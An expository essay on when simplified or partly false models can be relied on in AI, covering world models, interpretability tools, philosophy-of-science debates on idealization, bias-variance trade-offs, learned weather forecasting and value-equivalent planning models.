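# Judging Simplified Models in AI by Their Usefulness

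## What simplified models are and where AI relies on them

A model is a representation of an object or system that people or machines use to understand it or predict what it will do, and almost every model leaves something out. An ordinary street map leaves out gradients. This hardly matters to a driver. *Elevation Enabled Bicycle Router Supporting User-Profiles* (Krismer, Silbernagl and colleagues, 2016) points out that most cars have enough power to stay near the speed limit whatever the slope. For a cyclist, the shortest route on the same map may run over a hill and take longer than a flat detour. OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-built map behind many route planners, deliberately omits most elevations. It stores a latitude and longitude for every point, but the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:ele* page tells contributors to add an elevation only where it is significant, as at a mountain peak. Krismer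 and colleagues put the share of points with an elevation at 0.07 per cent.

Artificial intelligence relies on simplified models in two ways. A robot or game-playing program may use a model of its surroundings to choose actions, and researchers who study neural networks describe them in terms far simpler than the networks themselves. Both kinds of model omit a great deal and get some of the rest wrong, so anyone who uses one has to decide whether good results are enough to justify relying on it or whether it first needs to be checked against the facts.

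Krismer and colleagues' repair of the street map illustrates most of the vocabulary. They took heights from a space shuttle radar survey made in 2000, and stored for each stretch of road its average uphill and downhill slope and the share of its length that climbs. They set the slope to zero for tunnels, bridges, steps and stretches shorter than a metre. Steps are not flat, so zero slope is a *simplifying assumption*, a statement known or suspected to be false that people adopt because it makes prediction, planning or explanation feasible. Many philosophers of science defend this practice. The slope calculation in GraphHopper, the routing software the group started from, relied on a riskier assumption. It used only the heights of a stretch's two ends, so a road that climbed a ridge and came down to the same height on the far side counted as level.

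*Ground truth* means the independently known facts with which someone compares a model. For the bicycle router's travel times, it was ten rides the group had recorded. For an AI system, it may be the rules of a game, the real street plan of a city, or a planted circuit, a mechanism that researchers build into a network so that they know what a correct description of it should contain. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also allow a trusted simulator as ground truth.

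The *range of use* of a model is the set of inputs, tasks and time horizons for which someone relies on it. A flat map's range of use includes car journeys but not bicycle journeys in hilly country. Yu and colleagues argue that a model's fidelity can only be judged relative to a declared use. A model that generates video has to produce plausible pictures, whereas one that ranks candidate robot controllers has to put them in the right order. If engineers want to optimise a controller inside the model, they also need to know how easily the optimiser can exploit the model's errors.

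A *heuristic* is a rule that gives good answers in typical cases without representing what makes them right. For example, "follow the river" keeps a cyclist off most hills, even though the rule includes no information about elevation.

### Models inside a system and models of a system

A *world model* is an internal representation of an environment's states and how they change, which a system uses to predict or act. Researchers use the term loosely, and Yu and colleagues count at least six kinds of research object that go by it, including learned simulators and video generators. They distinguish a narrow definition, which requires the model to predict what would happen if the agent took a given action, from a broad one, which covers anything that predicts or generates future states of the world. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, prefers a broad definition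 and adds that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

A definition precise enough to test comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. It covers the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions to later work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the real living room into an image, a neural network turns the image into internal numbers, and from those numbers the network computes commands for the motors. Now suppose that one person looks at the room and marks the robot's place on a floor plan, while another reads the robot's place off the network's internal numbers. If the two marks always agree, the network contains a world model, namely the robot's place on the plan. Write $w$ for a state of the room, $\alpha$ for the camera, $f_1$ for the network's computation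 up to the internal numbers, $g$ for the reading-off and $\varphi$ for the marking by eye. The condition is then

$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

The definition requires both $\varphi$ and $g$ to be simple functions. Otherwise, a complicated enough $g$ could produce the agreement by itself, and the agreement would reveal little about the network.

Li and colleagues add conditions that rule out trivial cases. If an equally simple function could read the robot's location directly from the camera image, the network did not learn the model, since the data already contained it. If such a function could read the location from the motor commands, the task more or less forced the network to represent it, so they don't call the model "emergent". They call a world model causal if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way, and local if all of this holds for only some states of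 the world. They suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

Accurate output alone does not satisfy the definition. A programmer could write a tic-tac-toe program that predicts every next board perfectly from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly. It has to hold to a good approximation, and Li and colleagues note that what counts as good depends on context. A reading well above chance but far from perfect can be sufficient evidence that a network does more than memorise surface statistics. The network may still use a world model for only part of the task and assorted heuristics for the rest.

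Researchers' models of a system describe the network itself. Most come from *mechanistic interpretability*, which *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) defines as the field that tries to identify, in human terms, the algorithms that networks implement. Researchers use these models to predict what a network will do, explain what it did, or correct it. In a well-known example recounted by Li and colleagues, Alec Radford and two co-authors trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron whose value tracked whether the text was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when they held the neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. "This neuron carries the sentiment" is a researcher's model of the network, and a drastic simplification, because the neuron alone does not generally determine which character comes next.

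Li and colleagues treat the same neuron as a world model because its value represents something outside the network, the reviewer's feelings. The two descriptions are compatible. The neuron's value is part of the network, while the sentence about it is the researchers' description, and either can be wrong while the other is right. For example, researchers may correctly describe how a network tracks sentiment even if the network tracks it badly. A robot with a wrong floor plan runs into a chair, whereas a wrong description of a network doesn't change what the network computes but leads researchers to predict the wrong output or edit the wrong part.

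*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) draws a similar distinction between disciplines. Econometricians mainly want to understand the world, and they use "model" to mean a set of restrictions that data could refute. For reinforcement learning researchers, who want to act in the world, a model is "a simulator you can call".

### Networks and the tools for looking inside them

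A *sequence predictor* takes a series of items, such as words or game moves, and gives a probability for each possible next item. Large language models start out as sequence predictors for text. Most are *transformers*, neural networks that process a sequence in layers and update a list of numbers for each position. *MURANO* (2026) describes how the parts of each layer read from these lists and write their results back to them. Some of these parts, called attention heads, move information between positions, and others work on each position separately. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input.

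Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. The *training distribution* is the kinds of inputs the system trained on and how often each occurred. Inputs unlike these are *out of distribution*. A system's own actions can lead it out of distribution. Zhu describes a robot that learns by copying demonstrations, whose small errors lead it into situations that the demonstrations hardly cover, where it makes larger errors. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples.

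A *probe* is a small predictor that researchers train to read a quantity, such as a board position, from a network's activations. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the quantity, record the activations, and fit a simple function, often a weighted sum, that predicts the quantity from the activations. The function $g$ in the vacuum-cleaner example is a probe.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to test whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. *PatchLens* (2026) explains a common kind, activation patching, with a network that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts and saves the activation at one layer and position from the Eiffel Tower run. Next, they rerun the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at that layer and position with the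 saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the saved activation was enough to produce the Eiffel Tower answer on the Colosseum prompt. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere, and the experimenter tries another layer or position. Researchers often combine interventions with probes, because a probe can find information in an activation that the network never uses.

Researchers use a few standard kinds of simplified description for networks. A *linear feature* is a direction in activation space that represents a property. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, so the result is called a "sparse dictionary". A *circuit* is a small set of the network's parts to which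 researchers attribute a particular behaviour. For example, *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) looks among attention heads for the parts that let language models represent and retrieve single and plural entities. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a description of a network matches the computation that produces its output, and a description can be easy to follow without being faithful.

### States, actions and values

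The vocabulary for agents that plan comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical score. The *state* is the situation of the agent and its environment, such as where the vacuum cleaner is and where the dirt is. An *action* is something the agent can do. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as the amount of dirt the vacuum cleaner picks up. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it may assign probabilities to several of them. Often the agent observes only part of the state, for example because its camera faces forwards, so its policy has to rely on the history of observations and actions.

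The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The standard formula, which *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives in a compact form, is

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

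where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can collect one unit of dirt on its first step to the left, or three units on its fourth step to the right, and nothing else. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the trip to the right is worth $3 \times 0.9^3$, about 2.19, and is the better choice. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it is worth only about 0.38, and the machine should go left.

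A model of the environment lets an agent test such choices before it makes them. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, searches a tree of possible moves inside a learned model. Dreamer, a family of systems, learns its policy from episodes that its model generates. Such methods commonly estimate values through repeated updates. Each update sets the new estimate for a state to the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the state that follows. A model has *value equivalence* if it gives the same value updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions, where a value function assigns a value to every state. A floor plan that leaves out the colour of the wallpaper can have this property. Colour affects neither the dirt nor the robot's path, so omitting it does not change the updates for any policy and value function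 that do not depend on colour.

### What "it works" can mean

Saying that a model works may mean that it predicts accurately on familiar inputs. Developers usually check this by testing the model on data they held back from training. This test measures accuracy on the training distribution but does not show that the model will be accurate outside it.

They may mean instead that the model leads to good decisions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets a strict standard for this, requiring that the model's prediction change what the system does and that the changed behaviour turn out better than that of a matched alternative that does not use the prediction. Accurate predictions are neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions. A route planner whose estimates are a fifth too high on every road gets every journey time wrong but still picks the fastest route. Zhu describes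 the opposite case, a model whose encoder, which condenses observations into an internal state, outputs the same constant whatever it receives. The model predicts its own next internal state without error but is useless for choosing an action. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds a case that is harder to spot, in which training the model improves a robot's performance only by giving the robot better internal representations, while the model's forecasts remain unreliable.

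Or they may mean that the model succeeds on tasks nobody trained or tested it for. The flat street map gives usable driving times and good driving routes but fails for cycling. A network can likewise get excellent results on the task it was trained for and fail on others. One way to test for this is to fine-tune the network on a few examples of a different task in the same environment and see whether its earlier training helps.

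Descriptions of networks can also work in each of these senses. An account of a circuit may predict the network's answers on the prompts researchers used to derive it, may guide an edit that removes an unwanted behaviour, and may hold for kinds of prompts that nobody tried. The usual aim of such an account is to understand the network, but researchers cannot measure understanding directly. They therefore often use a *proxy task*, a measurable task chosen because success on it should indicate progress towards a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, researchers can score the removal of an unwanted behaviour by counting how often it still occurs, though an edit may succeed even if the account behind it is partly wrong.

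## When success in use justifies relying on a false model

People who keep using a model they know to be partly false usually rely on an argument of this form:

1. The model has served purpose P over range R.
2. The coming use has purpose P and lies within R.
3. So the user may ignore the model's known falsehoods this time.

Suppose a navigation company plans car journeys on a street map that leaves out hills. Past journeys took about as long as the map predicted, and tomorrow's will also be by car on the same roads, so the company keeps using the map.

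If the company starts using the map to estimate how much charge an electric car needs, the purpose has changed and premise 2 is false, because a climb that hardly slows the car still drains its battery. Premise 2 is also false if the purpose stays the same but the company applies the map to different cases, such as journey times for heavily loaded lorries, which slow down on hills.

A less obvious mistake is to describe R too broadly. The company may call it "car journeys in Europe" when nearly all its recorded journeys were in flat country. A small car towing a caravan over an Alpine pass then seems to lie within R, although no past journey tested the assumption of zero slope. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that past uses would have exposed the falsehood if it mattered for P anywhere in R. Even a long run of successes may not support that premise. If a falsehood causes a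 bad error in one use in a thousand, a hundred independent trials have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no such error. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 trials, and they have to resemble real use.

### Judging assumptions by predictions

The best-known defence of false assumptions comes from economics. In the 1940s, economists argued over whether businessmen really set output by comparing marginal cost with marginal revenue, as standard theory assumed. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, called the question largely irrelevant. He argued that no theory's assumptions describe reality exactly, and that they need only be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", which can be tested only by seeing whether the theory predicts accurately enough. He also held that an important theory must have descriptively false assumptions, because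 it explains a great deal with very little, though he added that false assumptions do not make a theory important.

Friedman's main example is the formula for falling bodies, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $s$ is the distance fallen, $t$ the time and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Physicists derive it for a vacuum. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and whether that is close enough to zero depends on the object dropped. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof and very badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there, because the ball reaches its top speed long before it lands. To decide how much error is too much, Friedman proposed comparing the formula with a rival theory, or weighing the benefit of a more accurate theory against the resources needed to use it.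 He also insisted that a statement of where the formula works is part of the hypothesis, and that people are especially likely to revise this part as experience accumulates. Anyone who uses the argument from success therefore has to say what R is.

Friedman applied the same reasoning to people. An observer can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player solves the equations of motion before each one, though nobody believes this is true. The observer trusts the prediction because a player who could not get much the same results some other way would not be an expert. This is a better reason than a track record alone, since it explains why the false description keeps working. It also suggests where the description might stop working, such as on a tilted table if the player became an expert on level ones.

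Friedman denied, however, that anyone can use a theory's assumptions to work out where the theory holds. On his account, the assumption of a vacuum is false for a feather because the formula fails, not the other way round. This is hard to accept as practical advice, because someone who knows that the formula leaves out air has a good reason to distrust it for feathers before dropping one. Friedman himself mentions a more general theory of falling bodies that lets physicists calculate the effect of some disturbing factors. Where such a theory exists, inspecting the assumptions is an easy way to anticipate failures. His essay can support more than one position, and Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, describes it as a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can build several methodologies.

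Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, thought that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption, any of which someone might express by saying "assume there is no air". Someone who means that air has a negligible effect on this ball's fall is making a *negligibility assumption*, which can be true even though the ball falls through air. Someone who means that the formula applies only in a vacuum is making a *domain assumption*. A physicist who leaves out the air to simplify the first stage of a calculation, and intends to put it back later, is making a *heuristic assumption*. Musgrave's "heuristic" refers to a step in working out a theory, not to a rule of thumb. He argued that Friedman's dictum that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions is false for all three kinds.

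Each kind of assumption needs different evidence. To defend a negligibility assumption, someone has to measure the effect of the omitted factor. A domain assumption requires a check that the case lies inside the domain, and a heuristic assumption requires a check that somebody did put the missing factor back. Musgrave conjectured that under criticism a negligibility assumption may turn into a domain assumption and then into a merely heuristic one, without anyone noticing. The navigation company might begin by claiming that hills make no difference to journey times. When lorry drivers complain, it replies that the map is only for cars. When drivers with caravans complain, it says the flat map is a first version and slopes will come later. Its engineers have assumed zero slope throughout, but the company has replaced a claim that drivers could test with a promise about future work.

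### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, describes several things people may mean by a model's quality, including accurate and comprehensive representation, relevant similarity to the target, and fitness for purpose. She has long defended the last. Evaluators who adopt this view test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a stated purpose, rather than trying to confirm the model itself, which they usually know to be false from the start.

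The hypothesis that a model is adequate can concern a single use or a type of use. A model is adequate in a single use if that use achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose, and the argument from success needs this stronger claim. A type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances as well as the target. Suppose forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict whether a storm surge will exceed dangerous levels at certain places within 48 hours. The model's adequacy depends on the coast, the storm, who uses the model, how they estimate the starting conditions, and whether the climate still resembles today's. If the forecasters switch to a cruder way of estimating the starting conditions, the model may stop being adequate.

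Evidence about a model's adequacy can come from how it is built as well as from how it performs, contrary to Friedman. If a climate model has no internal ocean dynamics, an evaluator can tell without running it that it is inadequate for studying how those dynamics will change. Performance is more direct evidence when evaluators can observe the model in the type of use that interests them, but often they can't. For example, they need to know whether a model correctly predicts where fallout from a nuclear reactor would go before a breach happens. They may test it on the spread of other materials elsewhere, but if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, success there offers only weak support.

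A false model can also give correct results because its errors cancel out. A route planner might underestimate travel time on hill roads by three minutes because it ignores slopes, and overestimate it by three minutes because it exaggerates the delay at junctions. Its total times would be right for those roads as long as they had the usual number of junctions. If the council replaced the junctions with a bypass, the estimates would be three minutes too short. An engineer who corrected only the junction delays would make the planner worse on the old roads.

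Climate scientists already judge some of their models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave less weight to some models in the CMIP6 group, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. This approach works less well when the people who make a model do not know what others will use it for. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose may not be a good test when the people who generate data are separate from those who use them. Developers who release a trained network for general use face a similar difficulty, because they cannot state P and R for every later user.

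### When the purpose is understanding

When a model is used for prediction, users can eventually compare its answer with the outcome. Scientists also use false models to understand things, and some philosophers think that falsehood can be an advantage here. Elgin (2004), in *True Enough*, calls such models, idealizations and thought experiments "felicitous falsehoods". They diverge from the facts but exemplify features they share with them, which makes those features easier to grasp. They are "true enough" for their purpose, and theories that contain them still have testable consequences. *True Enough*, a review of her later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as points when they calculate orbits.

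Elgin does not regard these falsehoods as temporary. In *True Enough* (2017), a summary of her book for the blog Imperfect Cognitions, she writes that practising scientists expect better models, not the plain truth, to replace the current ones. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she goes further and argues that scientists *ought* to neglect what a good model leaves out, because too much information hides the patterns that matter.

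Potochnik makes the case in more detail in *Abandoning Veritism*, which argues against the view that an explanation has to be true (veritism). She separates an idealization, such as the assumption that a gas consists of points that do not interact, from the representation built on it, such as the ideal gas law. The law should be approximately true of the gases it explains, but the assumption need not be. Her main example is cooperation. Game theorists explain it by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success, which is false of organisms that inherit their behaviour through genes. This assumption lets one explanation cover both bacteria and governments. Adding a particular species' genetics would make the explanation more accurate for that species but lose the general pattern. Potochnik concludes that the idealization helps because it is false, and points out that scientists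 keep using the ideal gas law even when more realistic treatments are available.

Several philosophers accept that idealizations are useful but resist this conclusion. As Potochnik recounts, Lawler and Pincock hold that idealizations help people reach an explanation without being part of it, Strevens holds that they show which factors make no difference, and Khalifa holds that people ultimately understand an explanation that is approximately true. For anyone deciding whether to rely on an idealized model, the disagreement matters less than it might seem. Potochnik herself says that the assumption about how strategies spread is informative because it indicates that real inheritance does not interfere with the pattern, and a biologist can check whether it does interfere in the population.

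A falsehood that is harmless for one purpose may not be harmless for others. Potochnik treats prediction, explanation, education and policy advice as separate aims of science that often conflict. According to a review of her earlier book, *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of her examples is a set of climate models with differing assumptions, which might be useful for prediction but not for understanding how the climate changes.

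### The dispute over machine learning

The argument about idealization also applies to neural networks. Researchers often explain a network's outputs with a much simpler model that approximates the network. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, drew on Elgin to defend this practice. Philosophers have traditionally required explanations to be true, but Páez thought nobody could meet this requirement for an opaque network's individual decisions, because its training data, weights and structure do not show why it made them. He proposed aiming for understanding instead, which can rest on a representation that is not entirely faithful. The right representation also depends on its audience, since a doctor or parole officer who uses a network will not acquire a computer scientist's expertise.

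Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compared these simplified explanations with scientific models, but they concluded more cautiously that most are at best reliable locally and misleading globally. In their example, a person hears that a creature has six legs and four wings and believes it is a bee. If the person is then told it has three wings, they will probably think the bee has lost one, but if told it has two, they may decide it is a fly. A linear approximation gives the number of wings a single weight, so it cannot represent a belief that hardly changes when one wing is missing but changes completely when two are. Mittelstadt and colleagues thought people can use such an approximation safely if they know where it is accurate, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. They added that researchers in the field generally avoided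 testing their approximations or working out where they were reliable. This objection concerns the range over which a false model is reliable, so it is consistent with Páez's general defence of using false models.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether scientists can use an opaque network to understand the world. She argues that the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it represents, rather than opacity. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter sit on a board and any counter with fewer than 30 per cent of its own kind among its neighbours moves to an empty square. The board ends up segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but researchers need evidence about real people's preferences and moves to show that such preferences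 actually do so. They can collect that evidence without examining the computer program.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Extensive evidence already links a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can add to doctors' understanding, although it is unreliable on darker skin because its training images showed mostly white skin. The second, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its makers suspected that the frequency of routine screening tests was a poor guide to who had the disease. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions rather than the development of disease. The third tries to infer sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and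 a straight person, it correctly identified which was which in 91 per cent of cases for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers presented this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network had picked up on grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, so its accuracy did not make the theory any more credible.

Sullivan has since added, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that a greater risk from error calls for stricter outside validation and more transparency about the model itself. The debate over her account continues. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without deriving them from an underlying theory.

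Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask whether better networks and better explanations could close the gap. Write $f$ for the real phenomenon, $h^*$ for the network that predicts it and $g^*$ for an explanation of the network. The scientist has a chain of approximations,

$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*.$$

Reliability measures how well the outputs of $h^*$ match the outcomes of $f$, and faithfulness measures how well $g^*$ describes $h^*$. Neither measurement uses information about how $f$ produces its outcomes, so even perfect scores on both would not show how it does so. Suppose a network predicted diabetes perfectly from how often doctors ordered a blood test, and a perfectly faithful explanation revealed this. A scientist would then know exactly how the network works, but would be wrong to conclude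 that blood tests cause diabetes.

Oh and Jin separate a strong reading of such explanations from a weak one. On the strong reading, the chain shows how the phenomenon actually works, which they say it cannot do by itself. On the weak reading, it offers a hypothesis about how the phenomenon might work. Even this needs outside support, such as an existing theory, agreement with systems whose structure is already known, or the possibility of an experiment. Without that support, we can't tell a feature that matters in the world from a quirk of the training data. They extend the argument to circuits. A correct account of a circuit tells us about the network, but it doesn't establish that the network's environment works in the same way.

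### Why a false model can predict better

Users often put up with a false model because the true one is too expensive or too complicated. When data are limited, a false model can also be the more accurate predictor. Suppose the outcome is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with an average of zero. A model $\hat f$ learns from a sample of past cases, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different $\hat f$. At a given input $x$, the expected squared error over all possible samples is

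$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The derivation splits the error $y-\hat f(x)$ into the noise, the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and the gap between the average prediction and this particular one. Squaring the sum produces cross-terms, which average to zero if the noise in new cases is independent of the sample. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over samples, typically because the model leaves something out. Variance is the error from fitting chance features of one sample.

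A simple model that is wrong on average can still predict better than a full model with no bias. Suppose the simple model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, the full model has a variance of 4, and the noise is 1 for both. The simple model's expected error is then $1+1+1=3$, and the full model's is $0+4+1=5$. This advantage depends on the amount of data, because variance often falls roughly in inverse proportion to sample size. If it does so here, the two models tie with three times as much data, and with four times as much the full model has the lower expected error, at 2 compared with 2.25. However, more parameters do not always increase variance, which also depends heavily on the training method.

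The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has used this trade-off to explain why people's simple rules can do well. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that ignoring information gives a heuristic some bias but lowers its variance. One such rule, "take the best", judges which of two options ranks higher, such as which of two cities is larger, by checking clues in order of reliability and using the first one that separates them. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared this rule with multiple regression across 20 data sets. Regression fitted known cases better, with 77 per cent correct against 75, but take-the-best did better on new cases, with 71 per cent against 68.

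These results support the argument from success only within R, because the new cases came from the same data sets as the old ones and the error formula describes cases drawn from a fixed source. More data of the same kind reduces variance but does not remove the bias, and a bias of 1 on familiar inputs may be far larger on unfamiliar ones.

### Learned weather models

Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve equations for its motion and heat. Learned models contain no such equations. They are trained on decades of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and they forecast further by using each prediction as the next input. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compared GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned model, with the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre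 for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. This is a strong case for premise 1 for a forecaster who wants to predict next week's ordinary weather.

A scientist might also want to use such a model to find out how far ahead anyone could predict the weather in principle. In conventional simulations, a tiny disturbance grows very fast at first, so even near-perfect measurements would extend forecasts by only a limited time. This is called the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether a learned model reproduces it. Differences between starting states that were about as large as today's measurement errors grew broadly as they do in conventional models, but much smaller differences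 lacked the fast early growth. Taken at face value, this result would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

Ordinary forecast scores could not have revealed this fault, because every real forecast starts with today's measurement errors. Selz and Craig's comparison is also limited, because they had to judge the learned model against physical simulations and theory rather than observations. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change.

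In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned weather model, FourCastNet, could serve the same purpose outside the range of conditions it was trained on. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes, then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without the strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Other versions, trained without strong storms in a single ocean basin, showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, so training on strong storms in one ocean helped the model forecast them in another. All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so a forecaster who compared them only on global accuracy would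 have had no reason to avoid the one that fails in the most dangerous storms.

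## Planning models trained to predict value and ignore the rest

Weather forecasters often discover which of a learned model's errors matter only after they start using it, but the designers of a planning agent can work out much of this in advance because they know how the agent will use its model. If the agent will use the model only to compute values, an error that leaves those values unchanged does no harm. Several influential agents therefore learn models that predict value and little else.

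### The Bellman update and value equivalence

Researchers call the repeated updates that improve an agent's value estimates *Bellman updates*. Given estimates $v$ and a policy $\pi$, one update replaces the estimate for state $s$ with

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right],$$

where $A$ is the action that $\pi$ chooses in $s$, $r(s,A)$ is the expected reward, $S'$ is the state that follows, and the average covers everything that chance may decide. Suppose a state pays a reward of 1 at every step and always leads back to itself, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from an estimate of 0, successive updates give 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and they approach 10, the state's true value. Repeated updates converge on the policy's true values from any starting estimate.

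The environment's rewards and transition probabilities enter this calculation only through the average. A model with quite different transitions can therefore replace the environment if it produces the same averages. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, based the definition of value equivalence on this observation. For a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a number to every state, the definition requires that

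$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V},$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the update computed with the model's rewards and transitions. The two sets put the model's range of use into mathematical form, which the navigation company with its flat map never did.

In a maze whose only reward is for reaching the goal, the value of a square under the best policy is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps to the goal. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that squares equally far from the goal have the same value. A model trained only to predict value could therefore predict that a step leads to the wrong one of two such squares and still value the step correctly.

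Each policy or function added to the sets places another condition on the model, so the class of acceptable models shrinks or stays the same. In the maze, adding a second goal in another corner would rule out many of the confusions that the first goal allowed. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model is acceptable, and no model is if the agent cannot represent a perfect one. If the model's rewards are right, adding a function that is a weighted sum of functions already in $\mathcal{V}$ leaves the class unchanged.

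Grimm and colleagues also calculated how fast the class shrinks. In an environment with ten states, two actions and rewards the agent already knows, the transition probabilities can vary in 180 independent ways before any conditions apply. If $\Pi$ covers both actions in every state, five independent functions in $\mathcal{V}$ leave at most 100 of these, and ten leave none. Letcher and colleagues prove related results about when an agent's values for many goals determine the true transition rule.

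Smaller sets $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ make more models value-equivalent, so an agent of limited capacity is more likely to be able to represent one. The conventional method, maximum likelihood, selects the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. It uses capacity on every transition, including those that don't affect any value, and Grimm and colleagues proved that it can miss a value-equivalent model even when the agent could represent one. They then compared maximum likelihood with learning value-equivalent models on small tasks, including moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Both methods used the same kind of data, collected by choosing actions at random, and the researchers varied how complex the models could be. Value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and their advantage was especially large when model complexity was tightly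 limited.

### Models that give every policy its true value

Value equivalence for all policies and all functions demands a perfect model, which defeats the purpose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, found a weaker condition that still guarantees good planning. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,$$

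where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value function that policy $\pi$ has in the model and $v_\pi$ the one it has in the environment. The model no longer has to give the right update for arbitrary functions, only the right final value for each policy. Many different models can satisfy this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy.

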